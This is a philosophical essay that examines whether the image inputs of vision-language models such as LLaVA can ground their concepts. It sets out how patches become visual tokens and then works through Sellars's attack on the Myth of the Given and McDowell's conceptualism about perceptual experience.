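# McDowell, Sellars and the grounding of concepts in vision-language models

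## How a model takes in an image, and what it would be for that intake to be conceptual

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a desk and the question "What colour is the mug?", it can answer "Blue". The same model can write captions, read charts and transcribe street signs. Most such models contain a language model, a network that has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Without images, a language model's only source of information about mugs is sentences about them. It is natural to think that images fill this gap and help make the words "mug" and "blue" in the model's answers be about mugs and a colour.

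A well-known philosophical argument seems to count against the idea that images can support a vision-language model's concepts. In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that something can justify a person's beliefs merely because the person receives it, without the person drawing on any concepts or other knowledge. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), concluded that perceptual experience must be conceptual, since otherwise it could not give anyone a reason to believe anything. The image that goes into a vision-language model is an array of numbers, which no one would call conceptual. Whether this leaves the model's concepts without support from its images depends on what the model does with the numbers and what philosophers mean by "conceptual".

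### From pixels to text

LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023, is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but it is easy to follow and its basic design is still the usual one. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the common template as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Most models still start from a pretrained vision encoder, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

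The model takes a square image of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, so the whole image is 338,688 numbers. Software cuts the image into 576 square patches, in 24 rows of 24. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 numbers. The grid is the same whatever the picture shows. One patch may hold a bit of the mug's handle and some of the wall behind it, and nothing marks the patches that cover the mug as belonging together. Later models often use more patches, which keep more of the fine detail needed to read text in a picture. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image tokens, gives a figure of up to 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT.

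The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can work on. It multiplies the patch's 588 numbers by a matrix of learned weights and adds information about the patch's position in the grid. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from the others. The final vector for the handle therefore depends on the whole picture, and it can carry the information that the curved blue strip is next to a blue cylinder.

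This encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions until an image and its own caption had similar vectors. The captions therefore helped shape the encoder before any language model was involved. But DINOv2, one of the encoders that *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) connects to language models, was trained on images without any text.

A small network, the projector, then maps each of the encoder's vectors into the language model's vector space, producing 576 visual tokens, one per patch. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of text tokens (words and pieces of words) and a table with one vector for each. The projector instead computes each visual token afresh, so its vector can be anywhere in the space, including at points that match no text token.

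The visual tokens and the vectors of the user's words now form one sequence. In the notation of Krojer and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

x = [p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, eₙ], with pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, proj is the projector, pᵢ is the visual token and e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the words. If the question comes to eight tokens, the sequence has 584 members, and all but eight of them come from the picture.

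The language model, Vicuna, runs the sequence through 32 further layers, in which the positions that hold words take up information from the positions that hold patches. It then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) summarizes the whole process as encode, reason, decode. "Reason" here means computing over vectors, which leaves open whether the model has reasons in the philosopher's sense.

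Training of this kind scores only the text. For an image with a caption y₁ … y_T, the developers adjust the weights so as to lower

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

which is the penalty for giving the actual next word of the caption a low probability. No term in the sum concerns the visual tokens directly. Nobody specifies what the vector for the handle ought to be, and a change in the weights that produce it counts as an improvement only if the words come out better.

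### Text alone, images added, images from the start

A text-only language model has only the table of word vectors, the layers and the prediction of the next token. Developers train it, often on trillions of words, to predict each token from those before it, and then train it further on sample answers and on human rankings of its responses (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Such a model can complete "the sky is" with "blue" and can tell a user that navy is darker than turquoise. It learns to do this entirely from how people have used the words. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar predicament, in which someone tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary but every definition leads only to more words.

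The simplest way to add images is to take a finished language model and a finished encoder, freeze both (their weights no longer change) and train only the projector between them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the first LLaVA, used a single matrix as the projector. Krojer and colleagues paired each of three frozen language models with each of three frozen encoders, making nine models. They trained each projector for 12,000 steps of eight captioned images, or 96,000 examples, which is very few by the standards of the field. An automatic judge still gave the models' captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, a standard model of similar size.

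A frozen language model learned how "blue" relates to other words before it received any images. The projector can only map blue patches to suitable places in a space that text has already structured. But developers often go on to train the language model too. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* started with LLaVA-1.5 after the projector's initial training, then trained the whole model, including the language model, on about 1.4 million more examples.

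Other developers train one model on images and text from scratch, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training. Some of them leave out the encoder. In the models of *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy* (2026), a single linear layer turns each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, into a visual token. The same layers that process the words then do the rest of the image processing. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes another encoder-free design, trained on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has an encoder, but its developers trained the encoder from random weights along with the language model.

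Brown and colleagues compared these options using the same data sources and the same total computation. An encoder that started from random weights did as well on questions about images as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse, even when the researchers enlarged the language model by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters. Scores on image questions also fell when training began with a long stretch of text alone, although the number of images stayed the same. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta, reports a similar effect called "vision laziness", in which a model that gets images late relies too much on regularities it has learned from text.

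"The model gets images" covers more than one condition. Two models may take in the same photograph but differ greatly in how much it affects their answers.

### What "conceptual" means

*Spin Control* (Byrne 1996), a comment on McDowell's book, gives the plainest account of having a concept. On this account, to have the concept SQUARE is to have a capacity to judge that objects are square. Someone exercises that capacity when she looks at a tile and judges it to be square, and also when she believes, with no tile in view, that the ones she ordered are square.

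McDowell sets a higher standard for conceptual capacities. In a 1999 lecture, which Willaschek published in *Reason and Nature* (2000), he ties them to command of a language, and with it to what Sellars called the space of reasons, that is, of justifying and being able to justify what one says. By that standard, someone with the concept SQUARE should presumably have some idea of what would count for or against a tile's being square.

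Conceptual content is the kind of content that judgments have, and it is available only to a subject with the relevant conceptual capacities. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) is the belief that one's car is in the driveway. A physicist could accurately describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that description would misstate the belief, because the owner does not think of the car that way and may lack the concepts to do so.

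Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Suppose a woman looks at two paint chips in very similar reds, red₂₇ and red₂₉. She sees that they differ, but she has no concept of either shade and judges both chips to be red. Her experience seems to represent more than her concepts can express. Gareth Evans, who brought the notion into the debate in 1982, doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. McDowell replies by appealing to concepts such as "that shade".

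An experience can have nonconceptual content even when the subject has the relevant concept. Most adults have the concept SQUARE, but if they could have had the same experience of a tile without it, the experience has nonconceptual content. Conceptualism is the view that the content of perceptual experience is conceptual, and nonconceptualism denies it. *Perception and conceptual content* (Byrne, 2013) separates two versions of each view. One concerns which concepts a subject must have to be in a given state, and the other concerns whether experiences and beliefs have different sorts of content. The paint chip example bears directly only on the first version, though some philosophers argue that the first implies the second.

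Nonconceptual content still represents something, so it can be accurate or inaccurate, as the woman's experience of the chips can. A bruise also has a cause in the world, but it does not represent the blow and so cannot misrepresent it. Millière and Buckner use this capacity for error to distinguish representations from mere effects. Calling a pixel array nonconceptual may therefore mean either that it represents a scene in a way that requires no concepts or that it represents nothing. McDowell's objection covers both cases. As Byrne points out, the Given in its traditional form has no representational content, but McDowell also counts Evans's nonconceptual experiences, which do have content, as a version of the Myth.

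It also matters whose concepts are at stake. David Marr's theory of vision posits states in the early visual system that register zero-crossings, a mathematical feature of the light pattern that helps to locate edges. Hardly anyone who can see has the concept of a zero-crossing. But these states are subpersonal, meaning that they belong to a mechanism inside the perceiver. Seeing a mug is personal, because it is the perceiver as a whole who sees it. A visual token seems much more like Marr's states than like seeing a mug. It is unclear whether anything in a model corresponds to the personal level, and the diagram of its parts does not settle the question.

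Evans also proposed a condition on conceptual thought called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. For example, anyone who can think that the mug is blue and that the plate is cracked can also think that the mug is cracked, whether or not it is. If a creature could have the first two thoughts but not the third, we would doubt that it had a concept of being cracked rather than a single fixed response to cracked plates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jacob Beck uses this constraint to argue that analog magnitude states, such as a rough impression of how many dots are on a screen, are nonconceptual because they do not recombine freely enough.

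### The argument against grounding by images

Referential grounding is whatever makes a system's words or internal states be about things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish it from four other notions called grounding. Philosophers disagree about what provides it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that pixel input is neither necessary nor sufficient. Engineers, however, use "visual grounding" to mean the ability to find the region of an image that fits a description, as when a model draws a box around the book with three teddy bears on its cover. A model could do this very well and philosophers could still disagree about whether its word "book" refers to books.

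The case against grounding by images takes what Sellars and McDowell wrote about people and applies it to machines:

1. Perception grounds concepts only if it gives reasons for judgments that use them.
2. Only conceptual experience gives reasons.
3. A model's visual input is nonconceptual.
4. So a model's visual input does not ground its concepts.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that a model's visual input gives no reasons, and premise 1 implies that it therefore grounds no concepts. This conclusion follows only if the visual input has the same role in a model that perception and experience have in the first two premises.

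Premise 1 adapts a claim that Abath (2008), in *Empirical Beliefs, Perceptual Experiences and Reasons*, attributes to McDowell and the British philosopher Bill Brewer and calls the Perceptual Reasons Thesis. The claim is that a subject has beliefs about the surrounding world only if her perceptual experiences serve as reasons for them. The reasoning is that beliefs are about the world only if the world constrains them, and that it can do so only through experience. That constraint could be purely causal, but McDowell and Brewer add that it must be rational, and that the experience must be the subject's own reason, as when she believes that it has rained because she sees that the streets are wet. McDowell takes this last step to be intuitively obvious. Abath's thesis concerns beliefs and premise 1 concerns concepts, but the two are closely related if a concept is a capacity to judge. If no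 judgment that something is blue is about anything, then the concept BLUE is not about anything in the world either.

McDowell bases his conceptualism on premise 2. He writes that experiences can stand in rational relations to judgments "only if we take it that experiences have conceptual content". Roughly, he thinks that a person must be able to put their reasons into words, at least minimally, and that whatever can be put into words is already conceptual.

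Premise 3 leaves open which stage counts as the input. The premise is hardest to deny if the input is the 338,688 numbers at the beginning. The encoder's vectors already depend on the whole picture and, with CLIP, on training that involved captions. Inside the language model, the visual tokens pass through the same layers as words, and what they carry there has to be measured.

The conclusion leaves open that a model has concepts and that its word "mug" refers to mugs. If a text-only model's words refer to things, that may be because of the people who wrote its training text, and the same applies to a vision-language model. According to step 4, the photographs add nothing to this reference, whether the model is a frozen language model with a projector or was trained on images from the start.

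## Sellars's argument against the Given

Sellars would have accepted only part of the argument against grounding by images. He thought that nothing nonconceptual can justify a belief, but that nonconceptual sensations help connect words with things. Both views are in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the text of three lectures he gave in London in March 1956.

Sellars attacked a picture of knowledge that most empiricists shared. On this picture, if every belief needed support from another belief, it seems that support could never begin, so something must support everything else without needing support itself. The Given was meant to be this foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, it would need to have some justification that does not depend on anything else the person knows, and to be able to justify other beliefs.

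Sellars argues that nothing meets both requirements. One belief supports another through inference, and inference needs claims, which can be true or false. A red patch in someone's visual field is not a claim, so nothing can be inferred from it. The claim "This patch is red" can support other beliefs, but Sellars tries to show that nobody can know it without knowing many other things.

Sellars accepted that people know some things without inferring them. For example, someone who looks at a mug and sees that it is blue has not worked this out from anything. But Sellars argued that such knowledge can still depend on other knowledge. His objection does not rest on the fallibility of the senses, since an experience that made a belief even slightly more credible all by itself would be just as much a case of the Given.

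### Sense data and the inconsistent triad

In the first half of the twentieth century, many philosophers believed that a woman who looks at a tomato is directly aware of a bulgy red patch, distinct from the tomato, that would be there even if she were hallucinating. They called such things sense data and the awareness of them sensing.

Sellars asks what exactly she senses. If she senses the patch, then sensing is not yet knowing, because what people know is facts (that the patch is red) and not things (the patch). If she senses that the patch is red, then sensing is a kind of knowing, and it requires whatever knowing a fact requires. Sense-datum theorists tended to want it both ways. Sellars sets out the trouble as three propositions that cannot all be true:

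A. Anyone who senses a red sense datum thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.

B. The ability to sense sense data is unlearned.

C. The ability to know that something is red, or that it is anything else, is learned.

If A and B are true, a newborn who senses red already knows a fact, which contradicts C. The theorist must therefore give up at least one of the three, and each choice causes a problem. A theorist who gives up A can keep sensations, and can even say that nobody could see that a tomato is red without them, but can no longer count having a sensation as knowledge. Giving up B separates sense data from itches, tickles and afterimages, which nobody learns to have and which were the theory's everyday examples. Giving up C means that babies are born able to classify things, whereas most empiricists thought that people have to learn this, perhaps along with the use of symbols.

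Sellars gives up A. He thinks it seemed plausible only because philosophers had confused two ideas. One comes from explaining perception. People sometimes seem to see a red triangle when there is none, and a natural explanation is that they are in the inner state, a sensation, that red triangles normally cause. The other comes from the search for foundations of knowledge. Seeing can mislead us, so philosophers wanted evidence that could not, and sensations looked ideal because they cannot be false. Sellars replies that a sensation, such as a toothache, cannot be true either.

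### Why "looks green" depends on "is green"

A defender of the Given can appeal to how things look instead of to coloured patches. I may be wrong that a tie is green, but I can hardly be wrong that it looks green to me now. "It looks green to me" is also a claim, so it can support other claims. Sellars has to show that nobody could first know how things look to them and then build the rest of their knowledge on that.

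Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a necktie shop and has only ever seen things in daylight. He can tell by looking which ties are green and which are blue. Then the shop gets electric light. John offers his neighbour Jim a tie that he takes to be green, but when Jim takes him outside with it, John sees that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties. Jim says that this would be a strange sort of change, and John agrees. The next time a customer asks about that tie indoors, John suppresses the urge to say "green" and says "blue". He infers that it is blue from what happened before, rather than seeing that it is. Eventually he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

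On Sellars's account, John's experience under the lamp involves the claim that the tie is green, just as it would if he were seeing a green tie. When we say "John sees that it is green", we attribute that claim to his experience and endorse it, whereas when we say "It looks green to John", we attribute it without endorsing it. So John has not learned to notice a new and more modest kind of fact, about the tie's appearance. Someone who could not think that a tie is green could not think that it looks green either, because they would have no claim from which to withhold endorsement.

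This explains why a tie can look red to someone without looking any particular shade of red, much as a person can believe that an obelisk is tall without believing that it is any particular height. A claim that something is red need not specify a shade, whereas an inner red patch would have to be some definite shade.

Some philosophers hoped to define colours by how things look, since it is necessarily true that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions. Sellars agrees that this is necessarily true, but says it is so only because "standard conditions" means conditions in which things look the colour they are. So anyone who uses the formula must already understand what it is for a thing to be red.

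Sellars concludes that having any colour concept requires having many other concepts. To have the concept of green, John must do more than say "green" when a green tie is in front of him and the light happens to be good. He must also know that this is the right sort of light for telling colours, which requires concepts of light, of ties that keep their colour when someone moves them, and of much else.

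Sellars offers the story as a persuasive alternative. Brandom acknowledges in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation* that Sellars does not try to prove that talk of looks could arise in no other way. Brandom also uses the story to explain why people cannot be wrong about how things look to them. Someone who says "It looks green" has held back from committing himself to anything, so there is nothing for him to be wrong about, and Brandom concludes that the sentence is not a report at all. Coates and de Vries (2010) object in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error* that this reading would make Sellars's analysis incoherent. The text seems to support them, since Sellars writes that a person who says "It looks green to me now" is reporting something about his experience. But "looks" still depends on "is" on either reading.

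### The space of reasons

If observation is not taking in the Given, something else must make John's "This is green" express knowledge. Sellars starts with the thermometer view, on which John knows that the tie is green if he has a reliable tendency to say so when, and only when, he is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars thinks this is partly right. John's reliability gives his words authority, because others can infer from them that there is a green tie in the shop. But John must also recognize this authority. He has to know that his saying "This is green" in decent light is a good sign that something green is there.

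Sellars makes his best-known remark in this context. He writes that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in the space of reasons, where what one says may need justifying, rather than giving an empirical description of it. Saying that John knows the tie is green, unlike saying that he weighs 80 kilos, credits him with a standing that he can lose if he has no answer when Jim challenges him.

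John need not go through any reasoning when he looks at a tie, since that would make his knowledge inferential, but he must be able to. Sellars gives an example of such reasoning in a later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man looking at an apple could reason that he has just found himself thinking "Here is a red apple", that nothing about the conditions is out of order, and that there is therefore good reason to believe that a red apple is in front of him.

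Observation reports and the rest of knowledge therefore depend on each other, but in different ways. Observations of particular ties are the evidence for a general belief, such as that a certain dye fades in the sun. But those observations count as knowledge only if the observer has general beliefs about light and about their own reliability. Sellars is willing to call observation reports a foundation in the sense that they provide evidence, as long as we also recognize that they depend on general beliefs.

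Sellars rejects two pictures of how knowledge is structured. One is an elephant standing on a tortoise, which leaves open what the tortoise stands on, and the other is a serpent with its tail in its mouth, which has no beginning. He thinks both are too static, and that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". When John gave up his claim about the tie's colour in the tie shop, he relied, for the time being, on the belief that ties do not change colour at the door.

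### What sensations still do

Sellars still accepts that we have sensations. He compares three situations: a man sees that an object is red, an object that is not red looks red to him, and there looks to him to be a red object in front of him when nothing is there. All three involve much the same claim, but so does merely thinking that there is something red in the room, which is not at all like seeing it. The three visual cases must therefore share something further, which Sellars identifies as a sense impression.

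Sellars uses a second story to explain how we could have come by this idea. In it, our imaginary ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour. One of them, Jones, wants to explain why people sometimes speak and act as if they saw something that is not there. He proposes that objects acting on the eyes produce inner states, which he calls impressions, and that the same states can occur when the usual object is missing. Later he trains the others to report their own impressions without inferring them from the evidence. They had impressions before Jones proposed his theory, but they needed the theory to notice them.

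An impression of a red triangle is a state of the perceiver that Jones models on a red, triangular object. The impression itself is neither red nor triangular. Jones mainly carries over the model's structure, so impressions resemble and differ from one another in ways that match the similarities and differences among the colours and shapes of visible things.

Impressions have a causal role. Without them nobody could see that a tie is green, and they help explain why a person comes to have that thought rather than another. But John cannot cite an impression as a premise, because it contains no claim. Sellars also allows that sensations of red may be causally essential to the link between the word "red" and red things, and he says that this link makes it possible for the word to mean what it does. So he would not accept premise 1 as stated in the argument against grounding by images, because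 on his view a state can help give a word its meaning without giving anybody a reason. McDowell thinks that Sellars was wrong to keep sense impressions in this purely causal role.

### Parrots, colour sensors and observers

Sellars calls the step from a perceived situation to a claim or thought about it a language-entry transition. An example is seeing a mug and saying "That's a mug". Speakers also make moves within language, such as from "This is red" to "This is coloured" or from "It's raining" to "The street will be wet", and moves out of it, such as saying that they will close the window and then closing it. An entry transition is not an inference, because it starts from a situation acting on the senses and not from a premise. It can still be correct or incorrect by the standards of the language's speakers.

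For Sellars, a word's meaning is its role in all these transitions. To say that the German word "rot" means red is to say that it does in German what "red" does in English. He adds that "rot" could not mean red if it were not associated with red things. Words of this sort therefore need entry transitions, but the association alone is not enough to give them their meaning.

Brandom develops this into a theory on which observation requires both a reliable disposition to respond differently to different stimuli and mastery of the concept's role in inference. Even iron has the disposition, since it rusts in some environments and not in others, and so do thermostats and land mines. Brandom imagines a parrot that says "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a competent English speaker would. The parrot doesn't grasp that being red follows from being scarlet, implies being coloured and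 rules out being green, so its utterance, unlike the speaker's, is only a noise and not a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

Suppose that John's shop has a parrot trained to say "That's green" and a colour sensor with a display, and that in daylight they sort the ties exactly as John does. Under the lamp, all three classify a blue tie as green. Jim then carries it outside, where it looks blue. John cannot consistently believe that the tie was green, that it is blue and that it has not changed, so he has to withdraw one of these beliefs. If he withdraws the first, he also has to be more careful about every other tie he has judged under that lamp. The parrot may say "That's blue" outdoors and "That's green" again indoors, but for the parrot neither remark counts against the other. An engineer can recalibrate the sensor until it is more accurate than John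 under any light, but the engineer, not the sensor, treats the old reading as an error. John therefore differs from the other two in having to revise his judgements when they conflict, not in being more accurate.

A language therefore could not consist only of observation reports. A speaker can make a report without inferring it from other claims, but other claims follow from what is reported, and a speaker who drew none of these conclusions would not be reporting anything.

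Experience has no essential place in Brandom's theory. He writes that, for Sellars's purposes, it makes no essential epistemological difference whether what responds to its surroundings is an artifact or a sentient organism. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) argues against this reading of Sellars. He thinks Sellars allows experience to do more than cause beliefs. McDowell has a point about the text, because Sellars describes seeing as an experience that contains a claim. But even if Brandom misreads Sellars, his theory of observation could still be correct.

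Brandom also asks for less than Sellars did. As Coates and de Vries summarize him, Sellars requires that a report be a reliable sign of what it reports and that the reporter know this. Brandom requires practical mastery, which is knowing how to tell what follows from what. Sellars explicitly denied that know-how was enough here and required knowledge of general facts. A machine that could draw the right inferences but had no view about its own reliability might therefore count as an observer for Brandom but not for Sellars.

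### Objections

If John can know by looking that a tie is green only when he already knows that his reports are reliable, it is hard to see how he ever learned that they are. Presumably he learned it from past cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. But to know about those cases, he would already have had to know that he was reliable, and so on back into infancy. Sellars replies that John must know now that those cases occurred, but need not have known it at the time. As a toddler, he said "green" to the peas out of trained habit, without yet knowing that they were green, but as an adult he can remember the peas and use them as evidence.

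This stops the temporal regress, but it requires accepting that people can remember facts they did not know when the facts obtained. It also leaves a kind of circle, because memory beliefs need authority too, and on Sellars's own principles John must know that his memory is reliable. Sellars can accept this because he holds that beliefs support one another and that we correct them as we go, but this will not satisfy someone who thinks that justification has to start somewhere.

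A similar worry concerns learning. If having the concept of green requires having many other concepts, a child seems to need all of them before she can get any. The reply to this worry is more convincing. A child can pick up habits of response one at a time, and they amount to concepts only once she has enough of them, suitably connected. Similarly, we can say that a child who has memorized a few French phrases does not speak French yet, even if we cannot name the day on which she will.

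Infants and animals are a harder case for Sellars. In 1956 he wrote that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". On this view, a dog that watches a squirrel run up a tree has sensations and reacts to the squirrel, but is not aware that the squirrel is in the tree. Many people would sooner reject Sellars's theory than accept this conclusion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars later conceded in his essay "Mental Events" that animals can represent an object as having some character and can make simple inferences, such as from smoke here to fire nearby. They cannot represent the general rule that where there is smoke there is fire, since they have no symbols for "if", "all" and "some". The concession does not bring back the Given, because the animal's representation of smoke supports an expectation of fire only through its connections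 with other representations. But it does mean that some kinds of awareness of how things are do not need language. In *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, O'Shea regards fitting such animal representations into a theory on which conceptual content depends on norms of inference as one of the main tasks that Sellars left behind.

Sellars considers candidates for the Given one by one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he has no complete list, so he shifts the burden of proof to defenders of the Given without conclusively refuting them. The encyclopedia's reconstruction of his argument also assumes that if one piece of knowledge presupposes another, it depends on the other for its justification. A defender of the Given can deny this. A traveller has to be able to read to learn from a timetable that a train leaves at nine, but her reason for believing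 it is the timetable, not her literacy. Similarly, John may need a great deal of knowledge before he can think that a tie is green, but once he can, his experience might justify the thought on its own.

Sellars has to answer that John's knowledge of his own reliability differs from literacy because it is part of what he would say if asked why he should be believed. So the argument still depends on the requirement that an observer recognize the authority of his own reports. The example of thermometers doesn't settle whether this requirement is right. Thermometers are reliable and know nothing, which seems to favour it, but they also have no beliefs, so a believer who is reliable but has never thought about his reliability might still know what he sees.

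## McDowell's argument that experience is conceptual throughout

McDowell accepts Sellars's attack on the Given, the idea that something can justify a belief just by being received. But he does not conclude from it that the senses only cause beliefs and that only other beliefs can justify them. He thinks that if this were so, beliefs would not be about the world at all. In *Mind and World* he describes philosophers as stuck on a seesaw between the Given and this sort of coherentism, and he offers conceptualism as a way to get off.

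McDowell's main concern, as he explains in the 1999 lecture that Willaschek published, is how thinking can be about reality at all, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. A guess that there is a mug in the next room is not knowledge, but it is about that room, and what is in the room makes it right or wrong. McDowell calls the worry about how this is possible "transcendental", roughly in Kant's sense, and he suspects that people who feel it often mistake it for a worry about scepticism. His question is therefore close to the question of referential grounding, although he asks it about people who already speak a language.

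### Excuses and justifications

Suppose a woman looks at a mug on her desk and comes to believe that it is blue. A defender of the Given says that her belief ultimately rests on an impact of the world on her senses that involves no concepts. McDowell objects that the Given "offers exculpations where we wanted justifications". If the impact simply produces her belief, she can't be blamed for it, because she couldn't help it, but that excuses the belief without justifying it. McDowell compares her to someone dropped by a tornado in a place from which she has been banished, who is not to blame for being there but still doesn't have permission to be there.

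A justification for believing that the mug is blue must favour that belief over the belief that it is green. An impact with no content cannot do this. A blow to the head might cause the woman to believe that the mug is green, and that belief would have the same kind of backing. She could notice that impacts like this one usually come from blue things, but then her belief about the impact, rather than the impact itself, would provide the justification. McDowell holds that one thing can warrant another only through relations such as implying it or making it probable, and that these relations hold only between items with conceptual content.

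McDowell finds the mistake in W. V. Quine, who wrote that our beliefs face "the tribunal of experience" but also took experience to consist of irritations of nerve endings. An irritated nerve can make someone drop a belief, but it cannot show that she was wrong to hold it, as a tribunal could.

### Davidson's coherentism

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whom McDowell admires, agreed that sensations justify nothing and concluded that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". On this view, light from the mug causes the woman's belief, but the belief gets its support from how well it fits with her other beliefs, such as that the lamp is on and that she put a blue mug there this morning.

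The usual complaint about coherentism is that a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be false, like the plot of a novel. Davidson replied that anyone who wants to work out what a speaker believes has to look at what makes her say the things she says. If blue mugs regularly lead her to say "blue mug", then her words are about blue mugs. He concluded that most of her beliefs about her surroundings must be true, so a belief that fits with the rest is probably true as well.

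McDowell replies that this answer comes too late, because Davidson takes for granted that she has beliefs with content and only then reassures us that they are true. He asks us to imagine that she is a brain in a vat, fed with electronic signals by a scientist. By Davidson's reasoning, most of her beliefs would still be true, since they would be about the signals that cause them. McDowell is not reassured, because this does not put her in touch with the world and only suggests that she knows less than she thought about what she believes. He says that on Davidson's theory thinking threatens to become "frictionless spinning in a void".

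This is a little unfair to Davidson, since on his theory the world affects both which beliefs people have and what those beliefs are about. What it doesn't do is give them reasons. The quarrel is over whether thinking can be about the world when the world only acts on it causally. McDowell's lecture sets out two thoughts that make this seem so hard to settle:

1. Thinking can be about the world only if it has to answer to the impressions that the world makes on us.
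2. Impressions are natural events, and thinking cannot answer to a natural event.

Together the two thoughts imply that nobody can think about the world, which cannot be believed, so one of them must be false. Davidson rejects the first and McDowell rejects the second. McDowell claims an advantage because he can explain why the second is tempting, whereas Davidson tells people to drop the first without explaining why it attracted them.

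That would help cure someone of the puzzle, but it is not evidence that the first thought is true. In the lecture, McDowell supports that thought mostly by saying it has "an intuitive appeal". Davidson could also try to explain this appeal. What our beliefs are about does depend on how the world affects us, and that causal dependence is easy to mistake for a rational one. Pietroski, who reviewed the book in 1996, thought McDowell's criticisms of the alternatives were less decisive than McDowell suggested, and he seems right about this.

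The choice between the two sides of the seesaw may also owe something to how McDowell pictures it. Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, observes that a spatial metaphor shapes the whole discussion. The space of reasons is pictured as a region inside a larger sphere, the realm of natural law, and one asks how anything could cross the border. A constraint on thought can come from outside belief without being a brute push, but this picture makes it seem that the constraint must be either a brute push from outside or one more belief inside. McDowell relies on the third option himself, since he thinks experiences can have content and give reasons without being beliefs.

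### Concepts that operate without our choosing

To reject the second thought, McDowell has to show that an impression can be both a natural event and a reason. He agrees with Sellars that explaining someone's belief by giving her reasons is different from explaining an event by laws of nature. But he denies that everything natural must be explicable by such laws. Children who learn a language acquire what he calls a second nature. Asking for and responding to reasons becomes as natural to them as walking. When light from the mug reaches an adult's eyes, the resulting impression is a natural event in the life of an animal, but it can also draw on abilities she acquired in learning to speak.

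McDowell explains how this works by drawing on Peter Geach, who in *Mental Acts* (1957) compared judging to putting words together in a sentence. To judge that the mug is blue, the woman has to exercise her concepts of a mug and of blue together, attributing the blue to the mug. Thinking of a mug and then of blue would not be enough, just as the list "mug, blue" is not a sentence. McDowell then models experience on judgment. When the woman sees that the mug is blue, the same concepts come into operation, joined in the same way, but she does not do the joining. She can decide where to look, but not what colour the mug will then seem to be.

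Her experience therefore has the same content as a judgment she could make but need not. John's tie, for example, still looked green to him under the shop's lamp after he stopped believing it was. Because the experience is already conceptual, McDowell finds its ability to justify a belief no more puzzling than one judgment's ability to justify another.

McDowell calls experience conceptual, even though it simply happens to a person, because the concepts involved must also be available for active thinking. If someone's supposed concept of blue operated only when blue things were in front of her, it would not be a concept. She must also be able to wonder whether a mug is really blue, reason from its being blue, and change her mind.

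But sharing a belief's content is not enough to justify it. If the woman daydreamed that the mug is blue, her daydream would have the same content as the belief but give her no reason to hold it. On McDowell's account, when all goes well, she takes in how things are through experience, so that the mug's being blue is itself open to her view. This does not happen in a daydream, and in an illusion it only seems to happen. So her experience has its authority because she sees the mug. Conceptual content is at most a condition that seeing must meet to give her reasons, and McDowell still has to show that it is one. He argues for this in his criticism of Evans.

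### The criticism of Evans

Gareth Evans, McDowell's colleague at Oxford, describes people as gathering information through perception, memory and what others tell them in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which McDowell edited after Evans's death. He holds that perceptual information is nonconceptual, and that it counts as conscious experience only if it is also available to a system that applies concepts and reasons. The woman applies concepts when she judges that the mug is blue, but the experience her judgment rests on has nonconceptual content.

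McDowell counts Evans's view as a version of the Myth, even though Evans does not appeal to bare impacts, because Evans wants experiences to give people reasons without involving the abilities that people use in reasoning.

McDowell illustrates what he thinks is missing with a skilled cyclist who shifts her weight by just the right amount as she goes round a bend. A scientist could explain why each adjustment is correct, given that she wants to stay upright and follow the road. But this would not give the cyclist's own reasons for the adjustments, since she probably has none. McDowell thinks nonconceptual information is related to the woman's belief about the mug in the same way. It could explain why her beliefs about colours are generally accurate, and a theorist could approve of the way the information leads to the belief, but she would have no reason for the belief.

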